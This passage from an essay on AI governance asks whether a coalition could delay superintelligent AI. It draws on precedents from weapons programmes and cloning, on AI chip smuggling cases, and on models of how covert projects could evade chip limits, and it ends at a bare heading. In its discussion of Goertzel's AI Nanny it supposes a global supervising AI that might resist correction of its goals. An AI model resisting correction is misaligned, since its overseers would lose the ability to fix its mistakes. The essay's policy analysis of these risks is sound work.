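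A simple DNA test could prove these claims if they were true, because a clone has almost the same nuclear DNA as the person it came from. Somebody might have secretly cloned a child, but everyone known to have tried wanted publicity, and after more than twenty years there is still no confirmed case.

Cloning a person would be difficult and dangerous. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They had transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogates to produce two healthy babies. At that rate, a human project would need about ten surrogates for each birth, and there would be many miscarriages. Scientists have been able to make cloned human embryos for research since 2013, so the main obstacle now is carrying one to term.

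People also have little reason to take these risks. Infertile couples can use IVF or a donor, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person who looked the same. Some grieving parents might still want one, as some pet owners do. An American company will legally clone a dog for about $50,000, and breeders have cloned champion polo ponies.

Comparing cloning with three-person IVF helps to separate the effect of the law from that of demand. The two require similar skills, because both involve moving genetic material into an egg, and they are illegal in many of the same countries. Clinics abroad sell three-person IVF but not cloning. They could have found a country with no law against cloning, so the lack of customers and the poor results probably explain its absence more than the bans do. The bans still had some effect, because they kept respectable laboratories from improving cloning.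 Cloning is therefore weak evidence that a coalition could block something that many people badly wanted.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then greatly expanded its own weapons programme from about 1973. Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to develop civilian medicines, ran much of the programme and employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

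The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, while some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

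Biopreparat is strong evidence against relying on large staffs to reveal secret programmes. If it had employed only 10,000 people, and each had a 0.5% chance of informing foreigners in a given year, about 50 would have done so every year. The first senior informant came forward after about sixteen years. Soviet scientists could not easily travel abroad or talk to journalists, and the state could punish their families at home. If either the American or the Chinese government controlled its scientists this closely, the other could not count on informants.

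Inspectors do not always solve the problem either. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations gave its inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq, but Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Laboratories that make such weapons look much like those that make vaccines. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea still have biological weapons programmes, and outsiders cannot easily check this. The ban on biological weapons has lasted more than fifty years mainly in the sense that few governments want them and none openly defends having them.

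### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-known private group to have pursued biological and chemical weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and several well-trained scientists. It began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, after Japan had outlawed them, but all its attempts to use them failed. It had more success with chemical weapons, killing eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until after the second attack.

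The sect kept the work going for about five years. Warnings included neighbours' complaints about fumes in July 1994 and sarin residues that the police found in soil near its compound later that year. The police moved cautiously because religious organisations had strong legal protection, and raided the compound two days after the Tokyo attack. No private group has carried out a comparable nerve agent attack since.

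This case supports both sides of the argument about covert projects. A rich private group can hide for years in a democratic country with a competent police force, even when it behaves suspiciously. But the sect's money and secrecy did not make up for its isolation from other experts, and it failed at the more difficult task. A private superintelligence project would face an even harder technical problem, though it could test its progress on a computer without neighbours noticing.

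### Secret nuclear programmes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the other members' nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and several members broke the rules.

| Secret programme | Run by | Approximate start | Exposed | Years hidden | How it came to light |
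|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | State | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Defector |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | State | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Inspections after a war |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | State | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Opposition group |
| Libyan uranium enrichment | State | 1997 | 2003 | 6 | Intelligence and a seized shipment |
| Syrian reactor | State | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |
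| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons | Private group | 1990 | 1995 | 5 | Police raid after an attack |
| He Jiankui's edited babies | Private group | 2017 | 2018 | 1.5 | Journalist and a public register |

The median for the five state programmes is ten years. This is only a rough guide, because intelligence services often knew something before the public did. For example, they had been watching Libya's suppliers for several years. The table also leaves out any programme that nobody has found, and including those would make the average longer.

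Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme led to a major change in inspection rules. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but they had access only to the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. Part of the secret programme was on the same site. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained the right, in countries that agreed to it, to visit undeclared places and test them for traces of nuclear material. A treaty on AI chips that allowed visits only to registered data centres would repeat that mistake.

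None of the four secret nuclear programmes in the table had produced a bomb when it was exposed. They needed large plants or reactors, equipment that few companies made, and many years to finish. This gave other states time to find them, even though detection was slow. The number of nuclear powers has also stayed lower than many people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975, and there are nine today.

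North Korea shows that finding a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992, inspectors discovered that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. After years of negotiations and broken agreements, it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other states could have attacked its reactor, but they feared a war that would devastate South Korea. The United States and China would have even more reason to fear attacking each other.

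Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with civilian nuclear power. A coalition against superintelligence could similarly promise to share the benefits of permitted AI, but it would find it harder to protect its members from a superintelligence that someone else had built in secret.

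### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has collected examples of restraint. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. Matuschak, in a piece of the same title, highlights her point that AI researchers hope to build something like a god, but the same community tends to make very modest proposals when it discusses how to slow down.

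Grace's examples include human cloning and genetic engineering, nuclear power, and research that ethics committees prevent. Another is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. An FDA safety rule obstructed human trials in the United States from 1979 until the agency withdrew it in 2006, and there is still no licensed vaccine. Nobody intended to block the vaccine worldwide, but other countries did not rush to develop it.

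Her colleagues have since studied such cases in more detail. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, includes geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth) and estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A country that received 2% of the lower figure would gain $20 billion a year, so the lack of any large programme is surprising. But most of this benefit would come later, when the planet is hotter, so governments have not yet faced the strongest temptation.

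AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also covers nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Neither has faced a lasting block. Some countries stopped building nuclear reactors while others continued, and British researchers ran a challenge trial for Covid in 2021, after the first vaccines had been approved. In 1974, biologists agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), but they met at Asilomar in California the following year and decided to resume most of the work under safety rules.

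The main objection to such lists is that they collect easy cases. A search for technologies that people declined to pursue will find some, just as a search for failed bans will find alcohol and heroin, but neither shows how often bans succeed. Many of Grace's examples offered little profit or involved obvious danger to patients. In a discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one participant argued that even nuclear power is a weak precedent for AI, because a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, whereas a reactor takes much longer to pay for itself. Politicians would therefore face more pressure to let AI companies continue.

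The objection is right about the odds, but Grace's main point doesn't require a representative sample. Her list contains enough exceptions to refute the claim that competition always forces somebody to develop every valuable technology. It can't show whether superintelligence would be another exception, because none of her cases combines such large immediate profits with so much military value.

### Which features helped, and whether the routes share them

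Bans have held best when the banned work needed equipment that was hard to hide or that few suppliers could provide, or when few people wanted the result. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Technology | Conspicuous inputs | Few suppliers | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes, for most states |
| Human cloning | Partly | No | Yes |
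| Edited babies | No | No | So far, but demand is growing |
| Superintelligent AI | Yes, for now | Yes | No |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes, for scanning | Yes | Yes, while AI is legal |
| Genetic enhancement of intelligence | No | No | Weak among states, growing among parents |

Nuclear weapons are the closest match for AI. Many governments want both, and both require equipment that few companies can make. Nuclear controls have worked fairly well for more than fifty years. But a bomb still needs material that takes a large, expensive plant to produce, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips an AI project needs. If that continues, AI will come to resemble biological weapons, which a state can develop in ordinary-looking buildings, except that demand for AI will be much stronger.

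Nuclear weapons also have almost no civilian customers, so a government can ban them without taking a product away from the public. But millions of people already use general-purpose AI and would like better versions of it. Once investors have money in a restricted technology, companies tend to hire lawyers, look for a friendlier country and lobby to change the rules, as the embryo companies have done.

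Brain emulation is currently the route on which a ban would be easiest to maintain, because demand for it is low and the scanning is hard to hide. A ban on AI would probably increase that demand, but it would not make the scanning easier to hide.

Genetic enhancement has the weakest protection of any route. Fertility clinics already have the necessary equipment, and restraint so far has depended largely on the danger to the child and a lack of customers. Embryo selection adds little danger and already has customers. A state that wanted a secret programme could also learn from the mistakes of He Jiankui, who was caught because he wanted to publicise his work.

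## Secret private projects and the length of the delay

A private group could evade a ban on superintelligent AI by waiting until better methods made the work possible with a few hidden chips. In a simple model, the wait would be about five to eight years if methods kept improving at recent rates, and nearly fifty if the coalition stopped most research. The group would also have to avoid discovery until it finished. Any single group would probably fail, but if many tried, one might succeed.

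### Who might try, and what they would lack

A company that already builds advanced AI has the necessary researchers. Scher describes such companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, as highly competent and generally law-abiding. They would find it hard to work in secret because the authorities know their offices, data centres and many of their staff. They also could not sell a banned system openly, so they would have trouble funding the work. A few employees might leave and continue the work, but they would not have the company's chips.

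Many thousands of people could afford the hardware, since 160 H100s cost about $5 million at the price in MIRI's draft treaty. Hiring researchers would be harder. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people at most have skills relevant to leading AI research, and each recruit would risk prison for work they could never publish. The funder might also be unable to tell whether the recruits were making progress. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several well-trained scientists, but its biological weapons failed.

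Criminal groups are more likely to supply somebody else's project than to run their own. They know how to avoid the police and where to buy smuggled goods, but they have few researchers and little reason to spend years on a project that may never work when they could sell their chips right away.

Academics who kept working after a ban would have the skills but not the hardware or the colleagues. If they make any progress at all, Scher expects it to come either slowly, with contributions from many people, or from a completely new approach to AI. A new approach is more worrying because it might need very few chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

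A fertility clinic abroad has embryologists, equipment and paying customers, and it may not be breaking any local law. But it lacks a reliable way to make eggs from stem cells, so it can offer only the modest gains of ordinary embryo selection. Its customers want a healthy, clever child, and few would pay for a research programme that might take decades.

### Smuggled chips

The best evidence about whether private groups can obtain controlled hardware comes from American export controls. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have sold them there without one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. For 2024, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate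 of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI combined two methods to reach it. One added up the chips in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

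The two results are close, but both depend on guesses. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. About nine-tenths of the chips on its list come from two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed reportedly imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found in its data centres. The US government has announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

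Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. On 8 December, the Justice Department announced that it had exposed another smuggling ring in Operation Gatekeeper. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that Donald Trump overshadowed the news the same day by allowing Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China.

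The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other people with diverting about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, in a scheme that allegedly began around October 2023. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that a contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026. The indictment accuses him of lying to a government officer who came to inspect servers that had already gone to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

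Also in October, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian computer company, who is accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. In September, Taiwan had indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). By November, the US government counted 17 defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office. Prosecutors have since demanded information from Nvidia, which they regard as a witness rather than a suspect (The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*).

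Most of the accused are businesspeople. If the charges are true, people with no training in espionage moved banned chips in large quantities for years. In the three cases with known dates, roughly two to four years passed between the start of the alleged scheme and the first charges.

But these smugglers were supplying a large country where, as Epoch AI notes, it is legal to sell the chips once they arrive, an advantage that a worldwide ban would take away. Enforcement was also weak. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double what the responsible American agency spends on enforcing export controls in a year. Sentences can be light too. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced a man to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI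 Chip Export Scheme*).

A coalition that included China could therefore do much better, though several hundred thousand chips would be missing from any register at the start. Nvidia told TechSpot that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre because the company won't support or repair them. But Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, and a group with 16 chips doesn't need a data centre.

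### How long before a few hidden chips are enough

Suppose that training a superintelligence would take an amount of compute C on the day the ban starts, and that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years, the requirement is C / gᵗ. A hidden project that can use at most H can do the training once C / gᵗ has fallen to H. Solving for t gives the delay:

T = ln(C/H) / ln(g).

Nobody knows C. One possible assumption is 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times the 10²⁶ that the largest training runs have probably passed. For H, suppose the project has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, and runs them for a year. They would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the requirement has to fall by a factor of 5,000. If g is 3, the estimate for pre-training alone, this takes

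ln(5,000) / ln(3) = 8.52 / 1.10,

or about 8 years. If g is 6, as in the study that combined many tests of ability, it takes about 5 years. If a ban cut g to 1.2, it would take about 47.

| Hidden H100s | Compute in one year (FLOP) | Delay at g = 1.2 | Delay at g = 3 | Delay at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 47 years | 7.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 160 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 34 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
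| 1,600 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 21 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 9 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |

These are the times until the final training run could start, and the run itself would take another year. A private group is most likely in the first two rows. A state, or a group that bought about 1% of the smuggled chips, would be in the last two.

The table also shows that restricting research matters more than the exact limit on chips. If g is 3, halving the limit from 16 chips to 8 would add about seven and a half months to the delay, while lowering g to 1.2 would add 39 years. To gain 39 years through chip limits alone, the coalition would have to cut the hidden project's compute by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁸, leaving it with less computing power than a pocket calculator.

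Having some limit still matters a great deal. With 16,000 chips and a g of 3, a project could begin its final run after eighteen months. Chip limits also slow research, because people need chips to test their ideas, so the effects of the two kinds of control partly overlap.

It is uncertain whether a coalition could get g down to 1.2, which would mean slowing progress to about a sixth of its pace at g = 3. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress is proportional to effort, the slowdown would be even larger, and at 10% the delay for 16 chips would be 78 years. But a guess about human researchers may not apply to AI systems that can do research themselves. A group with a capable model on hidden chips could use it to replace some of the scientists who stopped work to obey the law.

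C is the weakest part of the calculation. If it were 10²⁹ FLOP, the delay for 16 chips at g = 3 would be about 12 years. If it were 10²⁴, a rough estimate for thirty years of learning by a human brain, the delay would be about 18 months. The formula also treats progress as smooth. A single discovery that reduced the requirement by a factor of 5,000 would end the delay immediately, even if progress had been slow until then.

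### Staying hidden until the work is done

Suppose a private project needs 8 years and has a 30% chance of being discovered each year. Its chance of finishing undiscovered is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The 30% is a guess, but it implies that projects would last a little over three years on average before discovery, which is similar to the time before charges in the chip smuggling cases. Those cases omit any uncaught smugglers, so the true discovery rate may be lower.

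A coalition that faced only one such project could be fairly confident of stopping it. If 20 groups tried independently, however, the chance that at least one survived would be

1 − (1 − 0.7⁸)²⁰,

which is a little over 69%. If the yearly chance of discovery were 50%, this would fall to about 8%.

| Years in hiding | One project survives, 30% yearly discovery | At least one of 20 survives | One project survives, 50% yearly discovery | At least one of 20 survives |
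|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | over 99.9% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 17% | 97.5% | 3% | 47.0% |
| 8 | 6% | 69.5% | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 0.06% | 1.1% | 0.00005% | 0.001% |

Research restrictions also make secret projects less likely to finish, because a project that must make the scientific progress itself has to hide for the whole delay. If research continued openly, a group could do nothing illegal for eight years, read the latest papers, then buy 16 chips and hide only for the one year of training. With 20 such groups, at least one would almost certainly finish.

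The model assumes that the authorities learn nothing about the other projects when they catch one. In practice, secret projects might share a supplier, and Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal many earlier deals. In the extreme case, where all 20 projects are caught together or not at all, the chance that any survives 8 years is only 6% at a 30% yearly rate of discovery. But projects may also survive for the same reason, such as a flaw in the monitoring that the coalition hasn't noticed.

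The model also counts every hidden project as a success. Most would probably run out of money, quarrel, or spend years on an idea that does not work. If each undetected project had only a 10% chance of building a superintelligence, the chance of at least one success among 20 projects would fall from 69% to about 11%. That may be low enough for a decade, but new groups would replace the old ones. If 20 more tried every decade with the same odds, the chance of a success within fifty years would be about 44%. Later groups would actually have better odds as the methods improved.

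The model takes the number of attempts as given, but fear of discovery might reduce it. Finding a project is also not enough to stop it if a government protects it. States have hidden their own programmes better than private groups have hidden theirs. The secret state weapons programmes that came to light had stayed hidden for a median of ten years, or a discovery rate of about 7% a year. At that rate, one eight-year project would have a 57% chance of finishing.

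### Why a secret birth is different

A couple and a clinic could keep one enhanced birth secret fairly easily. The laboratory work and the pregnancy take about a year, and He Jiankui completed both in secret even though he intended to make the work public. If the yearly chance of discovery were 30%, most attempts would succeed, and a coalition that counted every enhanced child as a failure would fail almost at once.

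But one such child would not be a superintelligence, and with ordinary embryo selection might not even be unusually clever. One successful AI project could end a ban, because its owners could copy the system and give it more hardware. A genetic programme would have to succeed many times before it had much effect on the rest of the world.

A covert project would need about 1,000 pregnancies to produce a research workforce of 1,000 enhanced people. With that many women involved, at least one would probably report it, as in any private project with a large staff. A ban on genetic enhancement can therefore miss many small violations and still prevent a large programme, at least a private one.

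The delay formula can't give a date for this route because nobody has measured a g for genetics. The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory working openly on infertility could solve this without breaking any ban on enhancement. After that, a covert group would need a much smaller operation, but its first children would still take twenty years or more to grow up.

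### What a lasting block would take

At g = 3, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion in the twenty years after a ban. A single chip would then be far more than enough, unless there is a minimum amount of compute that every method needs. If that minimum were higher than any hidden group could reach, chip limits alone could keep the block in place. But the brain seems to learn with very little compute, which suggests the minimum may not be that high.

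Without such a minimum, the coalition would have to stop nearly all progress in methods or catch nearly everyone who tried to use them. Suppose the work eventually needed only common hardware, and 20 groups attempted it every year. For a 90% chance that none succeeded in a century, the coalition would have to stop about 99.995% of attempts in time, a rate no police force has come close to for any crime.

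Bostrom considered what such policing would involve when he set out his vulnerable world hypothesis in 2019. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn mostly helpful or mixed technologies, but the urn might also hold a "black ball", a technology that would almost certainly devastate any civilisation organised like ours. States today cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something forbidden, and they have no dependable way to solve their worst cooperation problems. Bostrom argued that both weaknesses would have to be fixed for civilisation to be able to survive such technologies in general.

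For the first, he imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would monitor the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could speak to the wearer or send the police. He estimated that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

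The names in this scheme are ironic (the device is a "freedom tag"), and Bostrom did not recommend building it. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2026) that his paper "doesn’t exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claimed that a general defence would need mass surveillance, and he left open whether the defence would be worth the drawbacks.

The system would do severe harm. Bostrom himself warned that a despotic government could use it to protect itself from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to leave dissenters nowhere to hide. Even an honest government would make many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people were working on secret AI projects, and the system accused one in every thousand innocent people each year. It would accuse about 8 million innocent people a year, or 800 for every person working on a secret project.

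The tags might also be a poor way to find AI research. A person writing a prohibited program looks much like any other programmer, so the monitoring system would have to understand the code. The tags also would not restrain a government that exempted its own scientists, so Bostrom thought surveillance would not be enough without some form of effective global governance. A world authority strong enough to inspect every state could stop a secret national project. But if people with a harmful ideology took control of that authority, there would be no outside power to oppose them.

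Goertzel thought people would be too slow to do this work and wanted to give it to a machine he called an AI Nanny. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) presents the Nanny as one way people might give up on building a superintelligence, which Chalmers would call a motivational defeater. They would build it either to prevent the singularity forever or to delay it until they understood how to make it go well. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes the design in more detail. The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a huge number of robots.

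The Nanny's programmers would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals or quickly making itself more intelligent. It would have to block dangerous technologies, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel admitted that 200 was an arbitrary number. Because of this time limit, the Nanny would delay superintelligence for a very long time rather than block it permanently.

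Goertzel argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that human authorities will not keep up. He also thought a Nanny AI would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that could safely improve itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted this. According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny AI would require solving most or all of the same problems. Goertzel had answered a similar objection by arguing that keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself is far harder than building a system that is forbidden to redesign itself.

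That is a reasonable point about self-improvement, but people would also have to specify the Nanny's goals correctly before it took control. A mistake might be impossible to fix, because the Nanny's inhibition against changing its goals could also make it resist correction. Goertzel wanted to instruct it to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its instructions. He conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too, and that the project would carry some risk.

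A more basic problem is that a coalition trying to prevent superintelligence would have to build what it had banned, since a system as far above people as people are above apes would be a superintelligence on most definitions. Goertzel's plan also needs either close cooperation among the most powerful governments or one group that installs the Nanny without asking anyone else. Governments that cooperated that closely might be able to enforce an ordinary ban for a long time, and a group acting alone would be the kind of project the ban was meant to stop.

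In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin makes a similar objection and proposes a global police system that uses only narrow AI, meaning programs built for limited tasks. He says China already uses a more limited version against ordinary crime. Narrow AI would be much less likely to escape human control, but whoever ran the police would control it.

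## What a delay would be worth

A ban on superintelligent AI might delay it by from about five years to nearly fifty, depending on how tightly governments restricted research. Several prominent supporters of a ban want a delay, whereas critics who call this "a mere delay" assume that only a lasting block would be worth the trouble. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would end once researchers knew how to build a superintelligence safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban with no time limit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but even they seem to favour building one eventually, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

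A delay has some value even if nobody uses the extra years well. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone whenever it arrived. If people now alive have 40 years left on average and face a constant risk of dying from other causes, a 20-year delay would give them an average of about 16 more years of life. A delay is worth far more if people use it to reduce the danger.

### What people would do with the time

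The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends restraint in a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He works at Anthropic but says he speaks only for himself. He thinks the time gained would be best used for alignment research. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so he wants AI systems to do much of the work. If they made it ten times as fast, three years with their help would achieve as much as thirty without it. For AI systems to help, though, the ban would have to leave researchers some advanced models and enough chips to run them.

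Carlsmith also wants the coalition to have a way of approving new systems once they are safe enough. National regulators already do this kind of work. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers trust it with their designs. But an international body would have inspectors from rival states, so an American company that explained why its system was safe might reveal its methods to China. Those methods could then reach covert projects and shorten the delay. Sharing everything openly would avoid disputes over leaks, but the leading country would lose its lead. Carlsmith has no firm solution, and he thinks this problem could prevent an agreement.

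Governments could also use the time to prepare for job losses, strengthen their defences against engineered diseases, and improve the ban itself. This benefit is the hardest to estimate, because governments may lose interest during ten quiet years instead of preparing.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith mainly recommends that governments give themselves the ability to stop if the evidence becomes more worrying, which he calls "building the brakes". They can do this without deciding now whether to stop. Registers of chips, trained inspectors and secure monitoring equipment take years to prepare, so a government that waited for clear evidence of danger might be unable to act on it.

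Suppose there is a one in four chance that later evidence will show a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that a pause would then reduce it to 10%. Being able to pause lowers the overall risk by 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 percentage points. In the other three cases, governments never pause, and lose only what they spent preparing to. The case for acting early is stronger if Barnett is right that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips and capable models spread.

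Governments could also abuse these powers, even without a pause. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if the world merged its AI projects into one or relied on a single country's military supremacy to enforce the rules. He is more comfortable with national regulators, which can approve or forbid a system without controlling it.

He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades, mainly because research on methods is hard to check. The first few years would also be the most useful, since researchers would make the easiest safety discoveries then. *Stop AI now* is less hopeful about short pauses by a single country or company. It argues that a few months or years may not be enough, because nobody yet knows everything researchers would need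 to work out.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects a safe superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so during each year of delay many people would die whom it could have saved. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

Humanity would also face its other dangers for longer. Carlsmith puts the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future at about 0.1% a year, or 10% a century. That risk could rise during a ban if existing AI systems help more people to make biological weapons. *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes for the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a further reason to fear these other dangers. Nobody has seen signs of a civilisation spreading across the galaxy, so something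 may stop nearly all civilisations from arising or spreading. The obstacle is probably not runaway AI, since an AI that had destroyed its makers could spread just as visibly. If the obstacle lies in our future, another danger must be greater than it looks. But it may lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins, so the absence of visible civilisations is only weak evidence of such a danger.

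Kurzweil warned that a ban might also leave the work to the least responsible people. Bostrom adds that a ban that exempted national security would move research into the armed forces, where it would focus more on destructive uses and receive less public oversight. Carlsmith fears that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states, which could then use AI to dominate them permanently.

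The last major drawback is a sudden jump in capability when the ban ends, which people in the field call an overhang. If a ban fixed the largest legal training run for ten years while methods improved threefold each year, the first run after the ban, even on the same chips, would be as effective as one with 59,000 times the compute would have been at the start. People would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. According to the reading group's notes, plentiful hardware makes the jump worse because it lets developers rely on brute force instead of understanding and gives small, less careful projects a better chance.

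Restrictions on research would reduce this jump as well as lengthen the delay. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the figure of 59,000 would fall to about 6. A coalition still in control could also raise its limits in steps, but not if the ban ended because a covert project had succeeded.

### Comparing the gain with the cost

A simple test puts the benefits and costs together. A delay of T years is worth having if

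fall in the risk of catastrophe > yearly cost of waiting × T.

Carlsmith suggests two figures for the loss from each year of delay. Someone who cares only about people now alive might use 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, while someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would use 0.1%.

Suppose the risk would be 20% without a ban, and that ten years of successful safety research would reduce it to 8%. That reduction of 12 percentage points is greater than 7.5 (0.75 for each year of delay), so the delay would be worthwhile both for people now alive and for humanity's survival. If research went slowly and the risk fell only to 15%, the 5-point reduction would still make the delay worthwhile for humanity's survival, but not for people now alive.

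| Ten-year delay, starting from a 20% risk | Risk at the end | Fall in risk | Cost for people now alive | Cost for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research goes well | 8% | 12 points | 7.5 points | 1 point |
| Safety research goes slowly | 15% | 5 points | 7.5 points | 1 point |
| Research goes well, but a careless group may finish first | 19% | 1 point | 7.5 points | 1 point |

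The last row assumes a 50% chance that a covert group ignores the safety research and builds superintelligence first, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then the average of 8% and 30%, which is 19%, so nearly all of the benefit disappears. Preventing careless covert projects therefore matters as much as the safety research.

The test slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because the superintelligence would have killed some of the people who die during the delay anyway. Correcting for this reduces 7.5 to a little over 6, which doesn't change any of the answers. More seriously, the test treats the delay as a single block. If research achieved 10 of the 12 points in the first three years, the other seven years would gain 2 points and lose 5.25. People who cared only about those now alive should then end the ban after three years, even though the full ten years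 would pass the test.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

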